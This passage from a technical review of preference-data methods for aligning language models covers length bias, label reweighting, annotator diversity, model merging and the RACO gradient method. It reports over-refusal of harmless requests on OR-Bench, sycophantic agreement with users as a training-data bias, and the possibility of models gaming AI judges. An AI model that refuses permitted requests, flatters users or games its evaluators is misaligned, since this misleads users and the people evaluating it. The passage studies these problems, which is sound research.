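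Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. Without a length correction, their method mostly selected pairs in which the preferred response was much longer than the rejected one. Selection by a general reward model had the same problem.

DPO can then amplify what remains. In their study of DPO data, Pan and colleagues derive the model that minimises the loss when the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws. Its probability for a response is proportional to

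reference probability × (frequency among preferred responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β).

Suppose 50% of the reference model's answers are long, along with 55% of the preferred responses and 50% of the rejected ones. If responses differ only in length and β is 0.1, long answers make up 88% of the optimal model's output. If selection changes the preferred and rejected shares to 60% and 45%, that figure rises to 99.8%. Training moves the model towards these optima but usually stops well before reaching them.

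### Zhang and colleagues' length corrections

Zhang and colleagues added two corrections to their scorers. The first is length-balanced sampling. For each aspect, they divide the pairs into those in which the preferred response is at least as long as the rejected one, with share f₁, and those in which it is shorter, with share f₂. They then draw the first kind with probability

sigmoid((f₁ − f₂)/τ),

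where τ is a setting called the temperature. If the original shares are 70% and 30%, a temperature of 1 changes them to 60% and 40%, and higher temperatures bring them closer to equal. A low temperature does the opposite. At 0.2, the first share would rise to 88%.

The second correction is a length penalty. They subtract ρ × (difference in length) from the gap between the two scores, both during training and when they use the scorer to select pairs. At their usual setting of ρ = 0.001, a response 400 tokens longer than the other loses 0.4 points.

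A scorer that can measure length can learn to cancel the two subtractions by adding ρ points per token to its scores. Its final gaps are then the same as if there had been no penalty. The penalty can work only if training stops before the scorer fully learns to do this. Zhang and colleagues train each scorer for a single pass over 30% of the pairs, which may be why the penalty helped. With a Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the win rate was 11.7% with no penalty, 13.8% at ρ = 0.001 and 11.9% at ρ = 0.1. On HelpSteer, the penalty raised the win rate from 6.9% to between 7.4% and 7.7%, whatever its size.

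A biased judge can hide the benefit of these corrections. In the head-to-head comparisons, selecting 30% of the pairs scored 1.24 with both corrections and 1.19 without them. At 50%, the scores were 1.22 with them and 1.27 without. Both differences are small, but a developer who relied on this judge at the larger size would have dropped the corrections, even though the method led on the length-controlled measure.

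### When reweighting helps

Reweighting can remove a bias if the developer knows which feature causes it, can measure that feature, and can separate it from quality. Length is the easiest case because a program can count tokens. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs of equally good responses, and the longer one won 600 times. Giving each of those 600 pairs a weight of two thirds reduces their total weight to 400, the same as that of the other 400 pairs. The reward margin for the longer response that best fits the data then falls from 0.4 to zero.

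The calculation changes if longer answers are somewhat more complete. Suppose unbiased annotators would prefer the longer response 55% of the time. Of the 0.4 gap in the labels, about 0.2 then reflects quality and 0.2 reflects bias. Equalising the two sides would remove both and teach the model that completeness has no value. The right weight on the 600 pairs would be about 0.81. But a developer cannot work out the 55% from the labels, however many there are, because they show only that the longer response won 60% of the time. Estimating it requires outside evidence, such as experts who check a sample for missing information, or test pairs in which one response is a padded copy of the other.

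Singhal and colleagues balanced all three of their datasets by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and AI judges preferred it to the model trained without balancing 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing can fail even for a feature as easy to measure as length.

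On WebGPT, balancing eliminated the reward model's positive correlation with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. This comparison is unfair to the balanced model because the test labels also favour long answers, and choosing the longer response would be right 55.7% of the time. The low accuracy still suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length.

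Singhal and colleagues had more success adding new pairs. They took responses that annotators had rejected and labelled each one as better than a response to an unrelated prompt. This halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy on any of the three datasets. The new pairs compare responses by relevance to the prompt, a comparison that reweighting the original pairs could not have added.

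A bias toward confident tone is harder to correct with reweighting. A developer could choose weights that make confident and cautious responses win equally often, but the pairs in which a confident false answer beat a cautious true one would still be labeled wrong. Finding those pairs requires someone to check the facts, and after that it is better to correct the label than to change the pair's weight.

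To address the bias towards agreeing with users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting the data by the validity of the user's claim, its subject and how open the user seems to disagreement. The audit needs a verdict on each claim, because reducing the weight of every pair in which the more agreeable response won would also penalise agreement with users who are right. When judging whether a response agreed inappropriately, their grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples. That is accurate enough to find large differences between groups of pairs, but the grader will misjudge some individual pairs.

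### Correcting several biases at once

Correcting one bias can create another. Take 1,000 pairs of equally good responses that differ in both length and tone:

| Preferred response | More confident | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 400 | 200 |
| Shorter | 100 | 300 |

Longer responses win 60% of the time, while confident and cautious responses win equally often. Giving the 600 pairs in the top row a weight of two thirds corrects the length bias, but pairs won by cautious responses then have 54% of the total weight. To balance both features, the developer has to give the longer, confident group the same total weight as the shorter, cautious group, and make the totals of the other two groups equal. For example, the first two groups could have a total weight of 350 each and the other two 150 each. The 100 pairs in the smallest group then get a weight of 1.5, so any mistakes in their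 labels count one and a half times as much. The unequal weights also add noise, which makes the 1,000 pairs equivalent to about 950 equally weighted ones.

The groups shrink quickly as features are added. Five features, each of which can favour the preferred response, the rejected one or neither, give 243 combinations. A dataset of 10,000 pairs averages about 41 pairs per combination, and some combinations will have none to reweight.

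Correcting a single bias can also leave the others for the model to exploit. In a paper on combining Bradley-Terry and multi-objective reward models, Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, a method that gives quality and length separate reward functions, using prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. A stronger reward model's scores fell as reinforcement learning with ODIN continued, and they concluded that correcting for length alone was insufficient. Their own method, which also learns ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, did better. The stronger reward model was also trained on preference labels, so the test could miss any bias it shares with the models it was judging.

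### Learning from noisy labels

Some methods try to find bad labels without knowing what caused them. A recent example is SelectiveRM, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Many earlier methods assume that every label of a given kind is equally likely to be wrong. SelectiveRM lets this likelihood vary between examples, so it can allow for more errors on difficult prompts.

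SelectiveRM scores single responses. It compares the labels in the data with the reward model's predictions, and the cost of matching a labelled response to a prediction is

distance between the two texts' meanings + difference between the label and the prediction.

Optimal transport finds the matches with the smallest total discrepancy. If every label had to be matched, the reward model would have to fit the wrong labels too, so SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction and ignores the rest. In an artificial example, matching 60% of the data left out every wrong label. The developer has to choose this fraction without knowing how many labels are correct.

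The definition of error covers systematic bias, because the chance of a mistake may depend on the response's length or tone. But the method detects a bad label when it conflicts with the labels of similar examples, which works only if most of those labels are right. Suppose ten similar responses are all confident and false. If two are mislabelled at random, the method can detect the mistakes because they conflict with the other eight labels. If a shared liking for confidence misleads eight annotators, the method will tend to discard the two correct labels. The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its limit on the reward model's true error is the matching cost plus a term for the remaining wrong labels, which stays large when those labels agree with each other.

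The same problem affects estimates of how many labels are wrong. The team used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained model rates as unlikely. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 39.0% in Anthropic's data. A low figure means that the labels are predictable, but a shared bias can also make them predictable. A high figure may overstate the errors because the team labelled each response separately, so a good response that lost to a better one can look mislabelled. To detect a shared bias, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as fact-checks or pairs written to differ in a single feature.

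## Whose preferences the labels represent

People disagree about how long a summary should be, or whether a grieving user should receive religious comfort, without anyone being wrong. Fact-checking can reveal a mistake that annotators share, but it can't settle these disagreements. The labels on such questions depend on which annotators the developer hired and how it instructed them.

### Instructions and annotators

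In the survey of six model families, Chalkidis looked for instructions on which objective comes first when two conflict, and found none in Bai and colleagues' paper on Anthropic's dataset. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret the objectives "as they see fit", hoping this would make the data more diverse. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For Llama 2, Meta told the people who wrote example answers to put harmlessness first on risky prompts.

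Such instructions change what a dataset's weight means. Depending on which objective comes first, either answer about igniting pyrogen could be preferred in a dataset called "helpfulness". Giving that dataset 70% of training would then push the model either towards the full calculation or away from it. Zhou and colleagues point out in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that words like "helpful" and "safe" have no fixed boundaries. Helpfulness can mean fulfilling a creative request, redirecting a dangerous one or admitting uncertainty about high-stakes advice.

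The labels also depend on how annotators are chosen. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, of whom 53% were in Southeast Asia and 75% were under 35. It selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers about sensitive content and about which responses were better. This removes careless workers, but also careful ones who disagree with the researchers. Anthropic didn't select for agreement, but its annotators all lived in the United States and 68% were white. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count only 115 annotators for the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

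### Pooled comparisons as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples are the annotator's identity and, in Anthropic's pooled data, whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count:

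Borda count of A = average, over all responses B, of the probability that a random annotator prefers A to B.

The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses and a reward model that can give each response any score.

A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from the paper, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the grant information makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of customers and 10 points better for the other 20%. On average, it is worth

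0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2 points.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, high-income students choose the answer with the information 27% of the time, and low-income students almost always choose it. That answer wins only 42% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out. The order reverses because a probability cannot exceed 100%, which is also why it reverses when a developer pools helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Giving the helpfulness dataset more weight doesn't fix this, because both groups' labels are in it.

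A better algorithm can't solve this with the same data. A 42% win rate could also come from customers who all find the information roughly a third of a point worse, and anonymous labels don't show which case is true. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

They also prove that pooling gives the right order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition might roughly hold for tastes in wording, but it fails for the grant information, which divides students far more than most advice does.

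Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants response A to win can mark down A's strongest rival in every comparison, even against responses they think are worse than the rival.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that return a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 77% on its harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of their score distributions reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This approach needs no record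 of who gave each label, but it can only detect that people disagree about a response and can't identify who holds which view.

### DPO with several types of annotator

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO. It divides annotators into types, each with its own rewards, and proves that DPO raises the probability of responses in the order of their Borda counts.

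The ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the data. In one example from the paper, adding a third response that neither of two types of people likes best reverses the order of the first two. The paper also estimates rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top choice for 9%. A developer who changes the mix of responses can therefore change whose preferences the ranking favors, without changing the weight given to anyone.

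Shirali and colleagues then look for a consistent loss, one that leads to the best model for the average reward if there is enough data. One exists if every type labels every pair and all types count equally. For K types, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(sum of the types' reward gaps) = e^(K × average gap).

Unanimous labels can therefore be used to recover the average gap, while anonymous ones cannot. The loss is −log sigmoid(K × m) when all K types choose A, where m is the margin for A, and zero when they disagree. In the college example, with one student of each type labelling every pair, both choose the answer with the grant information 27% of the time. Both choose the other answer only about once in 30,000 pairs, because low-income students almost never choose it. The model therefore learns to include the information, but the method discards the roughly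 73% of pairs on which the students disagree.

Reward consistency also keeps only unanimous pairs, but Shirali and colleagues prove that discarding the rest is unavoidable here. With more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models give them must ignore pairs on which the types disagree. As with objectives, unanimity becomes rarer as the number of types grows, and each pair needs a label from every type before it can be discarded.

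The method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's prompts and responses, with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, compared with 71.7% for the consistent loss. The simulation redrew the labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so no pairs were discarded. A developer with a fixed labelling budget could gain less from the consistent loss, or do worse than with ordinary DPO.

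A less demanding method needs only pairs of labels that came from the same person. From these, Shirali and colleagues estimate V, how much the reward gap varies between people, and use it to correct the win rate that DPO predicts:

predicted win rate = sigmoid(m) + ½ × sigmoid″(m) × V,

where sigmoid″ is the second derivative. If half the annotators have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0, the average gap is 1 and V is 1. Ordinary DPO expects a gap of 1 to produce a win rate of 73%, but the actual rate is 69%, so it settles on a margin of 0.8. The corrected formula also gives 69% at a margin of 1, so training can find the right average.

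This is a first-order correction, which works best when people differ moderately. In the college example, V is about 19, and the formula gives a win rate of −16% at the true average gap. Shirali and colleagues replace such impossible values with a small positive number before taking the logarithm, but the correction is still unreliable when a minority feels very strongly.

If developers know each annotator's type, they can instead train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the pairs for ordinary DPO. This uses all the data but takes more training and requires enough labels from every type.

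### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets record who gave each label. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. Zhang and colleagues at Meta released the larger Community Alignment dataset, with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table uses their figures.

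| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Individual annotators' labels available | no | yes | yes |

PRISM's participants mostly agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, and the average rating for that was 54. Their model preferences also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b was seven places lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral-7b was seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation may come from the topics people chose to talk about, which also affected the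 rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Small panels were more likely to make a poor choice, and panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that suited the US sample as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four.

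For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed nationally representative samples from the five countries, 15,000 people in total. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four responses, some of which expressed opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Opinions varied widely within every country. The 21 models that the researchers tested gave much more uniform answers, and their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

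Labels record preferences only among the answers annotators see, and models tend to give similar answers. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four independently written answers included at least one that expressed traditional values. An annotator who would have preferred such an answer usually could not choose one, and giving that annotator's labels more weight would not have helped. Asking the model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

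Zhang and colleagues then used PRISM's prompts to train models towards traditional, secular and other values. The trained models barely beat the starting models when they learned from PRISM's original responses, but won about 70% to 90% of comparisons when they learned from the more diverse responses. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the diverse data contains a learnable signal, but not that people would notice the difference.

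Community Alignment also has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers measure disagreement directly. Its many labels per person suit the correction that Shirali and colleagues propose.

### Reweighting groups of people

The simplest way to reweight people is to match each group's share of the weight to its share of the population. If low-income students gave 20% of the labels in the college example but make up 40% of applicants, their labels should get twice their current weight and the other students' labels three quarters of theirs. The answer with the grant information then wins 56% of comparisons instead of 42%. If low-income students are 20% of applicants, matching changes nothing and the answer the majority prefers still wins. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the grant answer's win rate to 63%, but the developer would then have to justify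 counting each low-income student four times as much as each high-income one.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train for the group with the highest loss, much as AutoMixAlign does for datasets. They use each group's loss without subtracting a specialist model's loss, and scale the weight updates to correct for small groups appearing less often.

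They tested the method on survey questions about politics, religion and other topics, with 309 to 712 questions each from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected one was a random other option. With IPO, a variant of DPO, worst-group training improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If they numbered the countries in the order listed, the method raised the weights of Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most questions, so weighting countries by the inverse of their size would have lowered its weight.

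Each prompt in this test included the country, so the model didn't have to compromise. Without such information, worst-group training in the college example would end at a margin of zero, since any change that reduces one group's loss increases the other's. The test also treated the most popular answer as the whole country's preference, which hides minority preferences within each country. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can be too cautious and reduce average performance, and that it helps little when groups are equally large and hard to learn.

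All these methods require data on which group each annotator belongs to. Anthropic's data doesn't include this, and the original HelpSteer2 release gave only average ratings, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that a later update added the individual ones. The paper recommends defining the target population first, then recruiting annotators with quotas for each group. Recording annotators' religion, income or ethnicity also means asking them for sensitive information.

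Each group also needs enough data. If 50 of 1,000 labels come from a group that should count for 20%, each of its labels gets a weight of 4. But the group's preferences are still uncertain, because a win rate near 50% measured from 50 labels can be off by 14 percentage points. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which trains reward models for individual countries on PRISM, reports many preference pairs for only seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Canada.

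In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) get around the shortage of annotators by using an existing survey of people's values. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned the respondents' answers into about 500,000 preference pairs. In tests on five countries, training a model with DPO on one country's pairs moved it closer to that country's profile in a separate study of cultures, reducing the error by up to 27.7% relative to strong baselines. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values.

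The 500,000 pairs represent only 2,000 people. Two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education divide them into 24 groups, with about four respondents per group in each country. Language models also wrote both responses in every pair, so the data partly reflects the models' predictions of how someone with certain survey answers would want a chatbot to behave.

Even with perfect data, a developer has to decide whose preferences should count. Agarwal and colleagues train a separate model for each country, but pooling their data would give India and Zimbabwe equal weight, although India has over 80 times as many people. Counting every person equally would leave Zimbabwe with almost no influence. A developer could also count only current users, which in the college example would favour the high-income students who already use the chatbot.

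### The case for and against averaging

Shirali and colleagues give a mathematical argument for averaging people's rewards. Adding 100 points to all of one type of person's rewards would not change that type's choices, but it could change which type is worst off, and so change the outcome of a rule that maximises the worst-off type's reward. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a ranking that such additions never change. Equal weight per person is then the natural choice, since any other weighting requires a reason to count some people more.

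Ramesh and colleagues avoid this objection by comparing losses, which do have a common zero. But a group's loss can be high because its members disagree with each other, and more training can't fix that.

A single averaged model is also practical when the developer can't tell who is asking, or when everyone should get the same answer, as with facts and safety rules. Zhou and colleagues accept a single score if the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable and open to legitimate trade-offs. Pooling comparisons limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. That limit hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

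The first problem with averaging people's preferences is measuring how strongly each person feels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who always chooses A over B appears to have a larger reward gap than someone who wavers. Averaging these gaps therefore gives more influence to decisive people, who don't necessarily care more.

Even an accurate average can be unfair. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three types of reader score summaries. The first type gives long summaries 4 points, the second gives short ones 4 points, and all three give medium ones 1 point. All other scores are zero. Long and short summaries have the highest average scores, but DPO slightly favours medium ones. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but a developer could reasonably prefer a summary that every type of reader finds some value in to one that two types find worthless. Shirali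 and colleagues accept that choosing how to combine preferences is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Zhou and colleagues also object that some losses should not be averaged. For example, a model shouldn't reveal one person's private data even if the answer would be useful to many others. Giving privacy labels more weight makes such an answer less likely, but strictly prohibiting it requires a rule separate from the average.

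## Combining models or gradients instead of data

Some limits of mixing and reweighting come from balancing objectives through the data, while others affect any method that learns from the same labels. Two alternatives help to distinguish these two kinds of limits, because they use ordinary preference pairs but balance the objectives at a different point. Model merging trains a separate model for each objective and then combines the models' parameters. Gradient methods train a single model, but compute a gradient for each objective and combine the gradients at every step.

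### Merging specialist models

A language model's parameters are a long list of numbers. If several specialists start from the same model, a developer can combine them position by position:

merged model = starting model + sum over specialists of [ weight × (specialist − starting model) ].

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00. Helpfulness training alone raises it by 0.30 to 1.30, and harmlessness training alone lowers it by 0.10 to 0.90. Adding half of each change to the starting value gives 1.10. Weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness give 0.98.

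Merging greatly reduces the training needed to search for a balance. Testing 66 mixtures of three datasets takes 66 training runs, while testing 66 merges of three specialist models takes three runs. Each merge still needs its own evaluation. A developer who later adds a fourth objective can train one more specialist and keep the first three.

The specialists' changes can pull a parameter in opposite directions, as they do here. Newer merging methods try to reduce this interference. DARE and DELLA drop some of each specialist's changes at random before adding them up, and Breadcrumbs drops the largest and smallest changes. TSVM uses singular value decomposition, which breaks each layer's change into simple patterns ranked by size. It keeps the largest patterns from each specialist and adjusts them to overlap less.

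In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang and colleagues add two refinements to TSVM and call the result RESM. RESM keeps more patterns in layers where most parameters barely change, and it weights each specialist by its share of the unusually large changes (outliers) in a layer. They describe the second step as suppressing noise from unreliable preference labels, but the formula gives the most weight to the specialist with the largest outliers, and they did not measure errors in the labels. Their evidence for noise is that handling outliers helped more when they merged more models.

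### Mixing and merging on two base models

Yang and colleagues presented their comparison of mixing and merging at NeurIPS 2025. They used ten preference datasets in five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. They started from two models that already followed instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and used DPO throughout.

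They tested three kinds of data mixing. In the first, they set the proportions by hand, trying three ratios and reporting the best. In the other two, they filtered the data using ArmoRM's scores or Hummer's conflict measure. For merging, they trained a specialist model on each of the five groups and combined these models with twelve existing methods and RESM.

Helpfulness was the average score on eight benchmarks, mainly of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Honesty was the share of 500 answers that contained no invented facts. Harmlessness was the average of two scores, the share of safe answers on Salad-Bench and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests on OR-Bench that the model answered instead of refusing. The overall gain was the average percentage improvement on the three objectives.

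The table shows the published gains in percent. The middle column gives the Llama 3 gains recalculated from the benchmark scores, with Salad-Bench as the only harmlessness test.

| Method | Llama 3 | Llama 3 without OR-Bench | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, proportions set by hand | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Mixing, ArmoRM | 7.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Mixing, Hummer | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Merging, simple average | 7.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
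| Merging, DELLA with TIES | 11.1 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Merging, TSVM | 13.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Merging, RESM | 15.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

About four fifths of RESM's gain on Llama 3 comes from OR-Bench. The starting model answered 27% of OR-Bench requests, and the merged model answered 69%. Merging also lowered the Salad-Bench score from 91.2 to 89.9. Merging therefore mostly corrected over-refusal, which is useful but doesn't show a better balance across all three objectives. When OR-Bench is excluded from the comparison, simple averaging did slightly better than RESM.

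Much of the correction may not need merging. The specialist for helpfulness with harmlessness gained 9.7% on its own, almost as much as Hummer, and answered 59% of the OR-Bench requests.

Mistral already answered 75% of these requests, so it had less over-refusal to correct. RESM improved the scores on both harmlessness tests, but its honesty score fell from 62.2 to 61.5. Hummer beat simple averaging here by 1.5 points.

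The choice of merging method mattered more than the choice between merging and mixing. On each base model, only three of the twelve existing merging methods beat Hummer's published gain, and only TSVM beat it on both. DELLA with TIES, a method that resolves clashes between changes, came second among the existing methods on Llama 3 but gained less than half as much as Hummer on Mistral.

Some of the published averages for Llama 3 don't match the benchmark scores they were calculated from. Recalculating them lowers ArmoRM's gain from 7.7% to 6.4% and Hummer's from 10.2% to 8.8%. Six of the twelve existing merging methods would then beat Hummer on Llama 3. The lead on honesty is still uncertain, because RESM and Hummer differ by 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 answers.

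The comparison is also weak evidence about human preferences. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for eight of the ten datasets, Llama 2 for one and people for one. The list is partly wrong, since Nvidia's human annotators rated HelpSteer, but AI models supplied most of the labels. GPT-4 models also graded the tests of honesty, over-refusal and chat quality. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4 rates highly could score well on these tests without being better for users.

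An earlier comparison, *Mix Data or Merge Models? Optimizing for Performance and Safety in Multilingual Contexts* (2024), also favoured merging. Across six languages, merging improved safety by up to 10% and general performance by up to 8%, though again some merging algorithms did not give consistent improvements.

### Why AutoMixAlign beat model averaging

Corrado and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared AutoMixAlign, which adjusts the dataset weights during training, with an equal average of the specialists' parameters. The table adds model averaging to their earlier results.

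| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by size | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| Model averaging | 39.4 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Model averaging beat weighting by size every time, and AutoMixAlign beat model averaging every time. Yang and colleagues found the same order on Llama 3, where simple averaging beat hand-set proportions but lost to the best data method. The two papers differ mainly in how strong their baselines were. Corrado and colleagues didn't test a merging method as advanced as TSVM, and Yang and colleagues didn't include a mixing method that adapts during training, so neither paper shows whether advanced merging or adaptive mixing works better.

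The tasks and metrics differ too. Corrado and colleagues tested coding instead of honesty and started from a model without preference training. They averaged raw scores, so raising the share of non-toxic answers from 52% to nearly 100% raised the average a lot. Yang and colleagues averaged percentage gains, which favoured large improvements from low starting scores, such as Llama 3's on OR-Bench. Corrado and colleagues' harmlessness test, Toxigen, cannot detect over-refusal.

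Merging also requires choosing how much weight each specialist model gets. When Corrado and colleagues raised the helpfulness specialist's weight from 50% to 75%, the AlpacaEval score rose from 12.2 to 15.7, but the share of non-toxic answers dropped from almost 100% to 78%. On helpfulness and coding, the same change raised the average score to 40.4, slightly above AutoMixAlign's resampling version. Testing these weights took little compute, but someone still had to decide how much toxicity was acceptable.

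### What merging inherits

Merging specialist models doesn't resolve opposite labels on the same pair, because averaging tends to cancel what the specialists learned from that pair. In the earlier experiment on BeaverTails, averaged specialists barely improved on the starting model when 90% of the pairs conflicted.

Averaging specialist models reduces their independent random errors but preserves biases they share, such as a preference for longer answers. Yang and colleagues note that modern preference datasets reward helpfulness whatever their stated aim, so training changes the specialists in some of the same ways even when they are named for different objectives. They also cite evidence that toxic behaviour in one specialist can carry over into the merged model.

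A developer still needs labels for every objective, because each specialist model needs its own training data. If none of the datasets contains a good compromise, merging might produce one by chance, but the method doesn't optimize for it.

### Correcting opposed gradients with RACO

Gradient methods act during training. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen and colleagues introduced one called RACO in February 2026. It calculates a separate DPO loss for each objective on the same batch of pairs, then finds the gradient of each loss. Two gradients are opposed if their dot product is negative, so a small gradient descent step on one loss would increase the other.

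Take a model with only two parameters. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so they are opposed. If the developer weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, DPO loss weighting takes the step

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.52, 0.24).

For a small step, the dot product with each gradient gives the improvement in that objective. Helpfulness improves by 0.52, but harmlessness gets worse by 0.12.

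RACO searches for a better step within a limited distance of the weighted one. The limit is c times the length of the weighted step, where c is a setting below 1. Within this limit, the basic method chooses the step that most improves whichever objective gains least. With c at 0.4, it adds a correction of length 0.23 in the direction of the harmlessness gradient. The new step, (0.38, 0.42), improves helpfulness by 0.38 and harmlessness by 0.11.

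The correction can too strongly favour an objective that the developer considers minor. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at the developer's weight for it, then rescales the correction to its full length. Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the uncapped shares are 0.3 and 0.7. The cap lowers the harmlessness share to 0.2, and rescaling makes the correction 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness. The cap makes no difference when the whole correction belongs to one objective, as in the two-parameter example, because rescaling restores what the cap removed.

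Chen and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one. They compared RACO with DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. When one objective had a weight of 0.8, the two baselines usually improved that objective and made the other worse, whereas RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front over five choices of weights, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

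These scores measure how strongly the model favours the preferred summary in held-out pairs. On a conflicting pair, the scores for quality and conciseness add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. RACO's joint improvement must therefore come from pairs in which the shorter summary was also the better one. It seems to learn more from these pairs without resolving the conflicting ones. No gradient method can improve both scores on a single conflicting pair, because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

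The results for written answers are more mixed. On BeaverTails, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's answers with the baselines' answers, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons across four models. At equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, and less than half in three of the eight match-ups. The published percentages all fit 166 comparisons per match-up, so results within about 8 points of 50% could be chance. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than some baselines but much more helpful.

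RACO makes better use of each step but converges only to points where fixed weights could also converge. It also adds a setting to tune, c, which Chen and colleagues set to values from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model. In one of their experiments, small changes around 0.4 made little difference.

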